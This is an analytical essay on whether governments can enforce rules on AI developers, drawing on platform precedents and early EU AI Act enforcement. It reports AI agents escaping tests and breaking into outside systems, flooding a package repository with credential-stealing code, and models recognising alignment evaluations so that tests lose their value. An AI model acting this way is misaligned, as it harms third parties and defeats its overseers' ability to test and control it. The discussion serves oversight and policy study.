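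How a state gets cyber capability affects how freely it can regulate. Buying it is quick, and the United States now buys it for many of its public security teams. But a supplier can refuse some uses, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. The NSA, which the Pentagon oversees, used Anthropic's Mythos Preview despite that dispute, which suggests the agency had no equally good substitute. That would give a supplier some influence over its customer.

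Most other governments test or use models on terms that a company has agreed to and can change. This may be enough for research, but it is a weak basis for enforcement, because a developer that expects a fine has less reason to give generous access. A legal right to test, like the Commission's, matters most when a developer stops cooperating.

Building its own capability gives a state more independence but costs more and carries risks such as theft. WannaCry spread using an attack tool that hackers had stolen from the NSA. Few countries could train a model to match Mythos. In Europe, the bank BNP Paribas and the AI company Mistral began developing an alternative during the dispute over access, according to The Next Web, but a private European model would still leave the EU dependent on a company. A cheaper option is to use an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, and run it on government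 computers. Epoch estimates that such a model would be about half a year out of date. That is probably good enough for analysing an attack or repairing old software, but a regulator could not use it to find out what a developer's newest model can do.

The balance also differs by country. The US government can switch off a developer's model and buy the best tools, so its weaknesses come largely from its own choices, such as the cuts at CISA. Other states' loss of relative capability is harder to fix, because they depend on foreign companies for both the strongest models and computing power.

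### How to tell who is ahead

Governments could record the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and each regulator's first test of it. If waits shorten only where regulators have a legal right to access, the law is responsible for the change. If waits stay long everywhere, companies control when regulators get access, even where regulators have a legal right to it.

The useful figures for attack and defence are how quickly public bodies repair serious flaws and how often attackers exploit them first. Counting only intrusions that stole data or stopped a service would exclude the many harmless attempts. Comparing well-staffed agencies with understaffed ones would help separate the effect of AI from that of budgets. The British institute could also repeat its hardest test with AI defenders on the network, using the same models on both sides.

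Regulators should also record who first discovers each incident involving an AI developer, because a regulator with real detection capacity would sometimes be the first. In the two July 2026 cases, a victim discovered one incident and the developer discovered the other.

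## What happened when states tried to govern digital platforms

Frontier AI laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record, so the closest precedent is the regulation of digital platforms. Like AI developers, platform companies are mostly based outside the states that regulate them, change their products quickly, and hold most of the information a regulator needs. Europe, Brazil and Britain have tried to enforce rules against them, with very different results.

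### Ireland's uncollected fines

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. A company deals mainly with the regulator in the EU country where it has its European headquarters. Google, Meta and TikTok all chose Ireland, so a small country's regulator polices them for the whole EU.

Ireland's data protection regulator takes years to finish its cases. In February 2020 it announced an inquiry into how Google used people's location data (The Star's *Ireland launches inquiry into Google's processing of location data* (2020)). It fined Google €403 million in September 2026, more than six and a half years later (The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026)). Some of the complaints behind the case dated from 2018.

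Collecting the money takes even longer. By April 2026 the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, had imposed €4.04 billion in fines and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%, according to its published list. Large technology companies had received 13 of the fines but paid only two, €17 million from Meta and €450,000 from Twitter. The other 11, worth €4.02 billion, were waiting for appeals, including a WhatsApp fine from August 2021. Banks, councils, health bodies and other mostly Irish organisations had paid 19 fines totalling about €2.6 million. The Google fine has since raised the amount imposed to about €4.5 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

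The main obstacle is Irish law, under which a company does not have to pay a fine until a court confirms it, and the regulator cannot collect anything during an appeal. This delay makes the fine less of a deterrent, even if the company eventually pays in full. If the company can earn 8% a year on its money and pays a €900 million fine 11 years after the breach, with no interest added, the fine costs it the equivalent of about €386 million at the time of the breach. In the earlier example, where the breach was worth €90 million, the probability of a sanction would then have to be 23%, rather than 10%, to deter the company.

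Hiring more staff has not solved the problem. The regulator grew from about 30 people in 2014 to about 250 a decade later, but its workload has grown too. According to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*, it received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45%, and concluded 11,734, up 12%. These figures imply that for every 100 cases it received, it concluded about 94 in 2024 but only about 73 in 2025.

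Other European regulators have also doubted that Ireland wanted to punish these companies hard enough. They can object to its draft decisions, and a board of EU regulators settles the dispute. In the 2021 case, Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp at most €50 million, but the fine rose to €225 million after the board intervened. In 2023, Ireland proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States. The board insisted on one, and Meta was fined a record €1.2 billion.

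### The European Commission against X

The Digital Services Act (DSA) gives the European Commission direct responsibility for the largest platforms, partly because of the experience with Ireland. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. It had roughly 130 people working on enforcement in early 2025 and planned to have 200 by the end of the year. It pays for these staff with a fee on the platforms, so it depends less on general taxation.

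The European Commission opened its case against Elon Musk's social network X on 18 December 2023 and fined it €120 million on 5 December 2025, according to *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (Bellissens, 2026). The Commission objected to X's blue checkmarks, which anyone could buy although they seemed to show that X had verified an account. X had also failed to give the public a proper database of its advertisements or let researchers use public data.

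X challenged the fine in court but paid it by March 2026. EU rules required it to pay or provide a financial guarantee while it appealed (TechCentral.ie's *X pays €120m fine to Europe over Digital Services Act violation* (2026)). The Commission therefore collected about six times as much from one company in just over three months as Ireland had collected from everyone since 2018. The same rule secured Google's €4.1 billion competition fine during a longer case. The EU's top court upheld that fine only in July 2026, eight years after the Commission imposed it (Law Society of Ireland's *Google loses appeal against €4.1 billion fine* (2026)).

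Changing what X does has been harder. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to open up its data and advertising records. An advisory board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because its audit measures were weak, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). In response, the Commission clarified several points and gave X six months to carry out the plan, followed by an audit. Outsiders will not know whether X has complied until at least January 2027, more than three years after the case began.

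The US government has meanwhile tried to make the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) harder to enforce. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who had promoted the DSA, from entering the country. In September 2026 the Justice Department asked to support X's appeal at the EU's General Court. It accused the European Commission of trying to regulate American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction", according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). That description fits X poorly, because the company has a subsidiary in Dublin and millions of European users.

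The pressure has not stopped the Commission. On 3 December 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI to impersonate public figures (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). But the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach that stage, and the pressure may have influenced decisions that outsiders cannot see, such as which cases to open and how large a fine to propose.

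When a law relies on companies to assess their own risks, companies can leave out serious ones, as the case of X's chatbot Grok shows. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to publish a yearly assessment of the risks its service creates. None of X's three reports so far mentions Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is part of X's service or a related system, and that the European Commission's investigation should settle which systems a platform must cover. An AI developer could exploit a similar ambiguity, for example by deciding that its safety framework doesn't cover models used only by its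 own staff.

### How Brazil made X obey

Brazil got results much faster. In 2024 Supreme Court justice Alexandre de Moraes ordered X to block accounts that he accused of spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and on 17 August it closed its Brazilian office, so the court had no local employee to hold responsible. On 30 August, after X missed a deadline to name a new legal representative, Moraes suspended the platform nationwide.

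In their 2006 book *Who Controls the Internet?*, Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argue that a government seldom has to reach a foreign company directly, because it can use local intermediaries as points of control. One of their examples is a French court that ordered Yahoo in 2000 to stop French users from buying Nazi memorabilia. Yahoo replied that this was impossible, but experts found that it could identify about 70% of French users by their internet addresses. Yahoo also had a French subsidiary whose assets the court could reach, and the company removed the items within months. Goldsmith and Wu add that making a forbidden service inconvenient is often enough, because most people will not go to much trouble to use it.

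Moraes used several of these points of control:

- The telecoms regulator told about 20,000 internet providers to block X.
- Banks froze accounts belonging to X and to Starlink, a satellite internet company that Musk also controls. The court later took 18.35 million reais (about $3.3 million) from the two companies to cover fines, about 11 million of it from Starlink.
- Anyone who used a virtual private network (VPN) to reach X faced a fine of 50,000 reais a day. A VPN sends a user's traffic through another country, which hides where they are.

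Starlink first refused to block X, then complied after a few days. On 18 September X became available again to many Brazilians because it had moved its traffic to Cloudflare servers, which providers could not block without also blocking many other websites. Cloudflare then helped the regulator separate X's traffic, and the block resumed. X named a representative on 20 September, blocked the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais in fines. Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October, 39 days after he imposed it.

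The money was trivial for Musk, so the loss of about 20 million users probably mattered more. Rival networks were also gaining users quickly. But Brazil acted this quickly by giving one judge a great deal of power. Moraes punished Starlink for a separate company's conduct and threatened to fine VPN users who had nothing to do with the dispute. In 2025, the United States sanctioned Moraes and imposed high tariffs on Brazilian goods, partly in retaliation for his treatment of American platforms. It lifted the sanctions that December, and X has remained subject to Brazilian court orders.

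### Britain and small foreign websites

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers websites anywhere in the world that have many British users. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can demand information and impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. By October 2026 it had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies, worth over £7 million in total. Only two companies had paid, for a total of £135,000, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee.

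Griffiths says Ofcom began with small services that posed particular risks, most of them foreign. If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise Ofcom has to find assets abroad and persuade a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places that require little information about their owners.

The American forum 4chan is the best-known case. It has no staff or equipment in Britain, but it has told advertisers that 7% of its users are British, according to Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). In April 2025 the British regulator Ofcom asked 4chan for its assessment of the risks from illegal content, and that October fined it £20,000 for not responding. Ofcom fined it another £520,000 in March 2026, mostly because it had no age checks to keep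 children away from pornography (Curcio, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*, 2026).

4chan and another forum sued Ofcom in Washington and lost in September 2026 because foreign government bodies are generally immune from such lawsuits. The judge did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States. But he noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution (Byrne 2026, *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*). Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told Parliament that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

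Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, calls this a defeat for Ofcom, and he is probably right as far as collecting the fines goes. But he also says that Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. Even if others quietly ignored Ofcom, this suggests many foreign companies cooperate with a regulator that would struggle to force them to.

Unpaid fines are also a misleading measure of compliance. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that, of the nine companies that had not paid by 20 October, four had blocked British visitors and three had changed nothing. A site that blocks British visitors no longer exposes British children to its content, whether or not it pays. In September a pornography provider introduced age checks as Ofcom fined it £730,000 (Ofcom, 2026).

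Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a site, or internet providers to block it. But it can do this only while the site is breaking the rules, and an unpaid fine alone is not enough. A site can therefore block British users, ignore the fine and reopen later. Griffiths suggests letting Ofcom seek an order over an unpaid fine or before a site reopens, and letting it extend existing orders to copies of a site without returning to court.

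Users can also get around the rules. When Britain made age checks compulsory in July 2025, VPN apps rose to the top of its download charts. Ofcom estimated that their daily users rose from about 650,000 to a peak of over 1.4 million in August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. The peak was under 3% of British adults, which fits Goldsmith and Wu's view that making evasion inconvenient is usually enough. But the people most determined to reach harmful content are the most likely to use a VPN.

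Ofcom has more power over companies with British offices and assets. In February 2026 it demanded detailed data on content moderation from Meta, TikTok and X, including how many users had seen harmful posts. X called this the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator. The three companies challenged the demand on five grounds, according to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), and the High Court rejected the challenge on 30 October. Meta's separate case about how Ofcom calculates fees and fines is still undecided, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026), and could matter more.

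### Software that misled inspectors

A regulator can have the right to test a product and still learn little if the product behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that made them do this. Official emissions tests took place in a laboratory, where a car's wheels turned on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The software detected a test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

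Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, paid them to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment, hoping to show that American diesels were clean. The researchers reported in May 2014 that two Volkswagens emitted far more than the limit, while a BMW was generally within it. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars, but regulators in California retested them and found that emissions were still too high. The company confessed in September 2015, after US regulators refused to approve its models for the next year. The scandal has cost it more than €30 billion in fines, compensation and repairs.

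European officials could have found this earlier. The European Commission's research centre had used similar portable equipment and reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. National authorities, several of them in countries with large car industries, did not look for the cause, and a European Parliament inquiry criticised them in 2017 for failing to do so.

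Uber deceived inspectors by working out which of its users were officials. In 2014 it began operating in Portland, Oregon, without the city's permission, and officials tried to catch its drivers by ordering rides. Uber used a tool called Greyball to identify these officials. Employees looked for people who often opened the app near government offices, checked whether their payment cards were tied to a police credit union, and searched social media. The app then showed those officials cars that did not exist, or no cars at all. Portland later found that Uber had used Greyball on 16 officials' accounts and refused 29 of their ride requests.

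*The New York Times* revealed Greyball in March 2017, using documents and accounts from current and former employees. Uber banned its use against officials within days. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, but no charges have become public. London's transport regulator cited Greyball among its reasons for refusing to renew Uber's licence later that year, though a court gave Uber a short-term licence in 2018. Uber therefore faced far lighter penalties than Volkswagen for deliberately misleading inspectors.

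In both cases, outsiders or employees found what official tests had missed. An AI developer could likewise give an evaluator's account a more cautious version of its model, and some models can themselves recognise when they are being tested.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | How long it took | Sanction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland and Google | Over 6½ years from inquiry to fine | €403m | Google cannot owe the money until a court confirms the fine |
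| EU and X | Almost 2 years from opening to fine | €120m | X has paid; changes due by January 2027 |
| Brazil and X | 39 days from suspension to reinstatement | 28.6m reais and a national block | X paid and obeyed |
| Britain and 4chan | 11 months from first demand to main fines | £520,000 | Not collected |
| United States and Volkswagen | 16 months from published road tests to confession | Over €30bn in total costs, worldwide | Volkswagen paid and recalled cars |
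| Portland and Uber | Over 2 years from first use of Greyball to exposure | No known fine for Greyball | Uber stopped using it on officials |

The size of a fine does not explain which companies obeyed. Brazil's fine was the smallest of the three against large platforms, but it came with the loss of a national market. Volkswagen confessed when regulators threatened its right to sell cars. These are only six cases, chosen partly because they became famous, so they cannot show how often such threats work.

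### What carries over to AI developers

AI regulators can probably collect fines from the largest developers. The European Commission fines providers of general-purpose models itself, so developers that appeal will probably have to pay or provide a guarantee, as X did. The AI Act also requires most foreign providers of these models to appoint a representative in the EU. Most frontier developers are more like Meta than 4chan because they have customers and offices in Europe. An order to withdraw a model would be a serious threat to them if they wanted to keep those customers.

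Independent testing should also work for AI, but only for models on the market. Researchers in West Virginia could test a Volkswagen on the road without the company's help. A researcher can buy access to a released model through an ordinary account and compare it with the version a regulator tested. Nobody outside the company can do this with a model that only its staff use. Regulators would then have to rely on inspections and on employees who speak up, like those who told reporters about Greyball.

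Long investigations would be a bigger problem for AI than for digital platforms. Google was still collecting location data six years after Ireland began its inquiry, so the decision mattered. An AI developer, however, may replace a model within months. If a case takes two years, as X's did, the regulator can punish the breach but may be too late to prevent harm. AI regulators therefore need quick interim orders more than platform regulators do.

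Blocking an AI model would protect a country less than blocking a social network does. When Brazil blocked X, Brazilians largely stopped seeing its posts. If Britain blocked a model that helped with cyberattacks, someone abroad could still use it to attack a British hospital. A block could also hurt the country that imposes it. Brazilians could move to another social network within minutes, but a hospital or bank that had built its systems around one model might need months to switch.

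Britain's experience with small foreign sites is the better guide to governing open-weight models. Websites that host the models can remove them, but copies may appear elsewhere, much as banned websites reappear at new addresses. Governments could also regulate data centres and chips, at least for the largest models.

### Capacity or will?

Enforcement can fail because a state is unable to act or because it prefers not to. In Ireland, a shortage of specialists could explain slow investigations, but not why the regulator proposed no fine for Meta after finding a breach. The regulator argued that ordering Meta to stop the transfers was enough, which may have been a sincere legal judgement. Still, Ireland depends heavily on taxes from technology companies, as the Apple case showed, so other countries had reason to be suspicious. The Irish parliament also chose the rule that delays payment during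 appeals, and could instead require companies to deposit the money first, as the EU does.

Britain seems willing to act against 4chan but lacks the capacity, because the site has no assets there to seize. More inspectors would not help. Parliament, by contrast, chose to limit blocking because it wanted courts to protect free expression and prevent a regulator from closing websites too easily. Looser rules would strengthen enforcement but somewhat weaken those protections.

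Brazil's case and Europe's diesel case show how much a state's willingness to enforce its rules can matter. Brazil's court had no unusual technology, and most governments could order banks and internet providers to do the same. European officials had the equipment and measurements to suspect the carmakers but did not follow up. American regulators had less at stake because diesels made up a tiny share of the American car market.

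AI explains almost none of these failures, so an AI regulator that took six years to impose a fine might only be repeating an old problem. The evidence that AI had weakened the state would be stronger if a regulator like the Commission, which has the power to collect fines quickly and has used it, began to fail only when it targeted AI developers.

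## How the first AI rules are being enforced

The European Union's AI Act is the first real test of whether a government can enforce broad rules on frontier AI, though enforcement has been under way for only four months. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has asked more than 30 companies for information. It has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems, but by early December it had not opened a formal investigation of either company. The United States, Britain and China use different methods, including incident reports and review before release.

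### What the AI Office can demand

The Act sets out the AI Office's powers in a rough order. The office starts by requesting information, and it can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough to judge compliance or if it suspects a systemic risk. Its last step is to order that a model be changed or withdrawn. The maximum fine for a large developer is 3% of worldwide turnover, half the percentage the Commission can charge a large platform under the Digital Services Act. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model.

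The office has some sources of information besides the companies. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential whistleblower tool, a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, which gives the office grounds to evaluate the model.

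It is less clear whether the Commission can question a developer's employees. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the Commission reserves the right to interview them during investigations. But the law firm Orrick (2024) read the Act as giving the Commission no direct power to hold interviews or inspect premises, except when it acts as a market surveillance authority, the body that checks finished products. Both accounts could be right if the interviews are voluntary, or if they concern a product such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own model. Neither kind of interview would help much with an internal test, where the engineers who watched the agents may know more than is in the documents.

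### The 36-person unit

The AI Office has 145 staff, according to a Commission official, including 38 in the AI safety unit, which evaluates models, and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The other four units do work such as promoting robotics and AI in health care. Press reports often describe the whole office as a team of 36, but that was Stan's figure for the safety unit alone, published in July, days before the official gave the newer numbers. In June, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had told Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

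The safety and compliance units together have about 72 people, or roughly two for each company that received a request. That is a small staff, but not a hopelessly small one, because only a few companies build the most capable models. CSIS's count implies that about 18 models exceed the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on those few developers.

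Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to increase its staff to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the AI Office. McNeil wrote that the expansion was already under way, but Soares reported that it depended on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 joined the safety unit, it would double but still have fewer than half the staff the think tanks want.

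### From the first letters to planned investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to send them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026), a lawyer who represents providers says the office had been very cooperative until then, but now expected companies to have worked out whether the rules covered them and to have prepared their documents. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

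More than 30 companies received the requests, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Most of the questions concerned safety and copyright. The Commission also pressed providers that had not published the required summary of their training data. Failing to publish one is the easiest breach to detect, because anyone can check whether a summary exists.

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office documents about their agents' intrusions. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relays a Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

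On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The early steps of enforcement have therefore worked reasonably well. The Commission identified the companies, sent its questions and got replies from the two that mattered most. It has not announced any use of its power to evaluate a model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has checked those replies itself. Enforcement has not yet produced proof of a breach, sanctions or changes in companies' behaviour.

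The pace of enforcement so far resembles that of the Digital Services Act, which began to apply to X in late August 2023. The Commission opened its case against X that December and fined it two years later. An AI case that opened in January 2027 and took as long would end in January 2029.

### Does the law cover a model in testing?

The main legal dispute is whether the AI Act applies to what happened in these tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a provider puts a model on the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the researcher Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment a product reaches the market. On this reading, the Act does not cover a laboratory accident, even if it affects someone else's servers.

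The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. The law's purpose supports this, since a duty to prevent loss of control would be of little use if it began only after the most dangerous tests were over.

The Act's exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that this exclusion applies to an agent that reached the internet and broke into a company, since the agent was operating in the real world. But it could lose if it relied on this argument alone, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. That definition fits a planned trial better than an escape.

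A case against OpenAI may be easier to bring because one of the models involved was already on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, explains that an internal model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, two days before the intrusion began. The Commission could therefore argue that OpenAI had failed to manage Sol's risks, and ask about the internal model as part of the same incident.

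That route depends on luck, because if only the internal model had taken part, the Commission would have had to rely on its broad reading of the law. A company that kept its most capable model for its own staff might then avoid the Act altogether. An order to withdraw such a model would also achieve nothing, because the model was never on the market.

Another difficulty is that the intrusions took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaching duties they already had. OpenAI and Anthropic may argue that the Commission cannot punish them for conduct before that date, although it could still penalise a misleading reply to its October requests. The Commission would not have to prove that either company intended the attacks, because the Act allows fines for negligence. OpenAI's decision to continue its test after a monitoring alert could be relevant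 to whether it was negligent.

All of these uncertainties can be explained without AI. Legislators designed most of the Act for finished products and added the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. They also gave companies a year to comply before fines began. The law fits the technology poorly, partly because the technology changed quickly, but Parliament and the member states could amend it.

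### Which incidents companies must report

The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay. LawAI points out that the definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI systems and fits models poorly. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack that causes no physical damage may not qualify.

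The Commission's guidelines and the code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches to this list, but neither document binds the courts. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face intrusion. It did not report an earlier incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

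Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems incident, while LawAI considers the duty uncertain. If the Commission agrees with Soares, the failure to report would be a simpler case than the intrusions themselves. The Commission would only have to show that OpenAI knew about a reportable incident and didn't report it, not that its safety measures were inadequate. LawAI suggests clarifying the definition of a reportable incident and treating companies that report all their incidents more leniently. Leniency would encourage honest companies to report, but it would influence the others only if there were a real penalty for not reporting.

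### American states and the federal government

California's S.B. 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the state appears not to have penalised any developer under it. Arnold and Llerena criticise the law's high thresholds, and LawAI finds that it also does little to help officials understand an incident after it is reported. The developer has to state only when the incident happened, why it was reportable and whether the model was in internal use, and add a "short and plain" account of events. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has no power under S.B. 53 to order a technical investigation or a follow-up.

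Large developers also send that office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries cover unreleased models, an area that the EU disputes. However, they include only the assessments that a developer chose to carry out, so a company that looks less carefully for risks has less to disclose.

In response to the Hugging Face intrusion, an executive order directed state officials to recommend amendments to the law, including a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. LawAI wants companies to report any autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not it causes harm. Its proposal would also let the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, and require developers to keep evidence for five years. The office would then work more like an accident investigator than a recipient of reports, and would need specialists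 as well as the new powers.

New York's RAISE Act, which will require incident reports within 72 hours, does not take effect until January 2027, so its enforcement cannot be judged yet. The clearest example of a state using compulsion over the agent incidents is Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI, and Alabama has no frontier AI law. General legal powers can therefore matter as much as rules written for AI.

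The federal government has mostly tried to limit what states do. Besides creating the task force to challenge their laws in court, the Trump administration has considered withholding some federal AI funding from states with "onerous" rules, CSIS reports. In March 2026 it also asked Congress to override state laws it considers cumbersome. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could take up the time of lawyers a state needs for its own cases.

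The federal government wants to see new models before the public does. After Anthropic announced Mythos, the White House considered a compulsory review, but the order it issued in June created a voluntary one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which is a lot of work for its small budget. The government showed that it can act within hours when it used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, also in June, but it lacks a law that lets it find and punish ordinary safety failures.

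### Britain tests and China registers

Britain's AI Security Institute has more technical staff than the AI Office's safety unit, and its tests of cyber capability are among the most demanding any government has published. But it has no statutory powers. Developers can set conditions on the early access they give the institute, or withdraw that access, and they can release a model regardless of the test results. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but has not yet done so.

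This arrangement has worked because developers value the tests, which find flaws they would like to fix before release. The institute also publishes some embarrassing results, such as Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. Cooperation would be harder to sustain if a bad result led directly to a fine. Britain's institute is a capable inspector, but it has never had to deal with an unwilling company.

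China checks many generative AI services before the public can use them. Under its 2023 rules, a company whose service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. By the end of March 2025, companies had done so for 346 services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

A 2024 technical standard set numerical requirements for the assessment. The company had to write at least 2,000 test questions and try at least 1,000 of them on its model, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. It also had to show that the model refused at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Officials can check these numbers more easily than they can check compliance with a vague safety framework, but companies can also easily train their models to meet them, as with any published test.

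China also acts against AI products after their release. Its internet regulator said it had dealt with more than 3,500 in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. This suggests that officials are well able to register and remove services, but much of the system deals with political content, fraud and privacy, so the campaign is little evidence of whether they could detect a model that deceives its developer. The 2023 rules also exempt companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they largely don't cover internal models, and the EU's rules may not either.

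The table compares how far each system reaches along the steps of enforcement.

| | Information | Checking the model | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Formal requests to more than 30 companies | Legal power, but no announced use | Up to 3% of turnover, or withdrawal from the market |
| California | Incident reports and quarterly summaries | No specific power in S.B. 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
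| US government | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary testing | None for ordinary safety failures |
| Britain | Voluntary agreements | Regular, demanding tests | None |
| China | Registration before public release | Company tests against set standards | Refusal of registration or removal of the service |

### When the developer holds the evidence

In all these systems, officials depend heavily on what developers tell them. An independent review by the evaluation group METR, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), suggests how much this matters. It examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

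METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. METR gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

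A regulator that read only the public report would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. The AI Office can demand the full version, but California's emergency office has no such power under S.B. 53. Even the full version would not have settled the question, because METR objected mainly to the methods. Regulators cannot learn of a danger from a company's test results, however honestly it discloses them, if the tests cannot detect it.

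Independent tests have a similar weakness, because the models may recognise them. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good results are harder to interpret when a model might behave better because it suspects a test.

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would behave dangerously in real use, and that its test catches 80% of such models. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

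(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 2.2%.

Now suppose a dangerous model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and that it suspects one 96% of the time. The test then catches only 3.2% of dangerous models (0.80 × 0.04), and a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 9.7%. This is a worst case, but it shows how AI could weaken enforcement even if the regulator's budget and staff stay the same.

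Volkswagen's software did something similar, and road tests exposed it. The AI equivalent of those road tests would be to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use. Those records belong to the developer, so the regulator would again need the company's cooperation or a legal power to demand them. The comparison would also miss dangers that had not yet appeared in real use.

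### A young regulator or one already behind?

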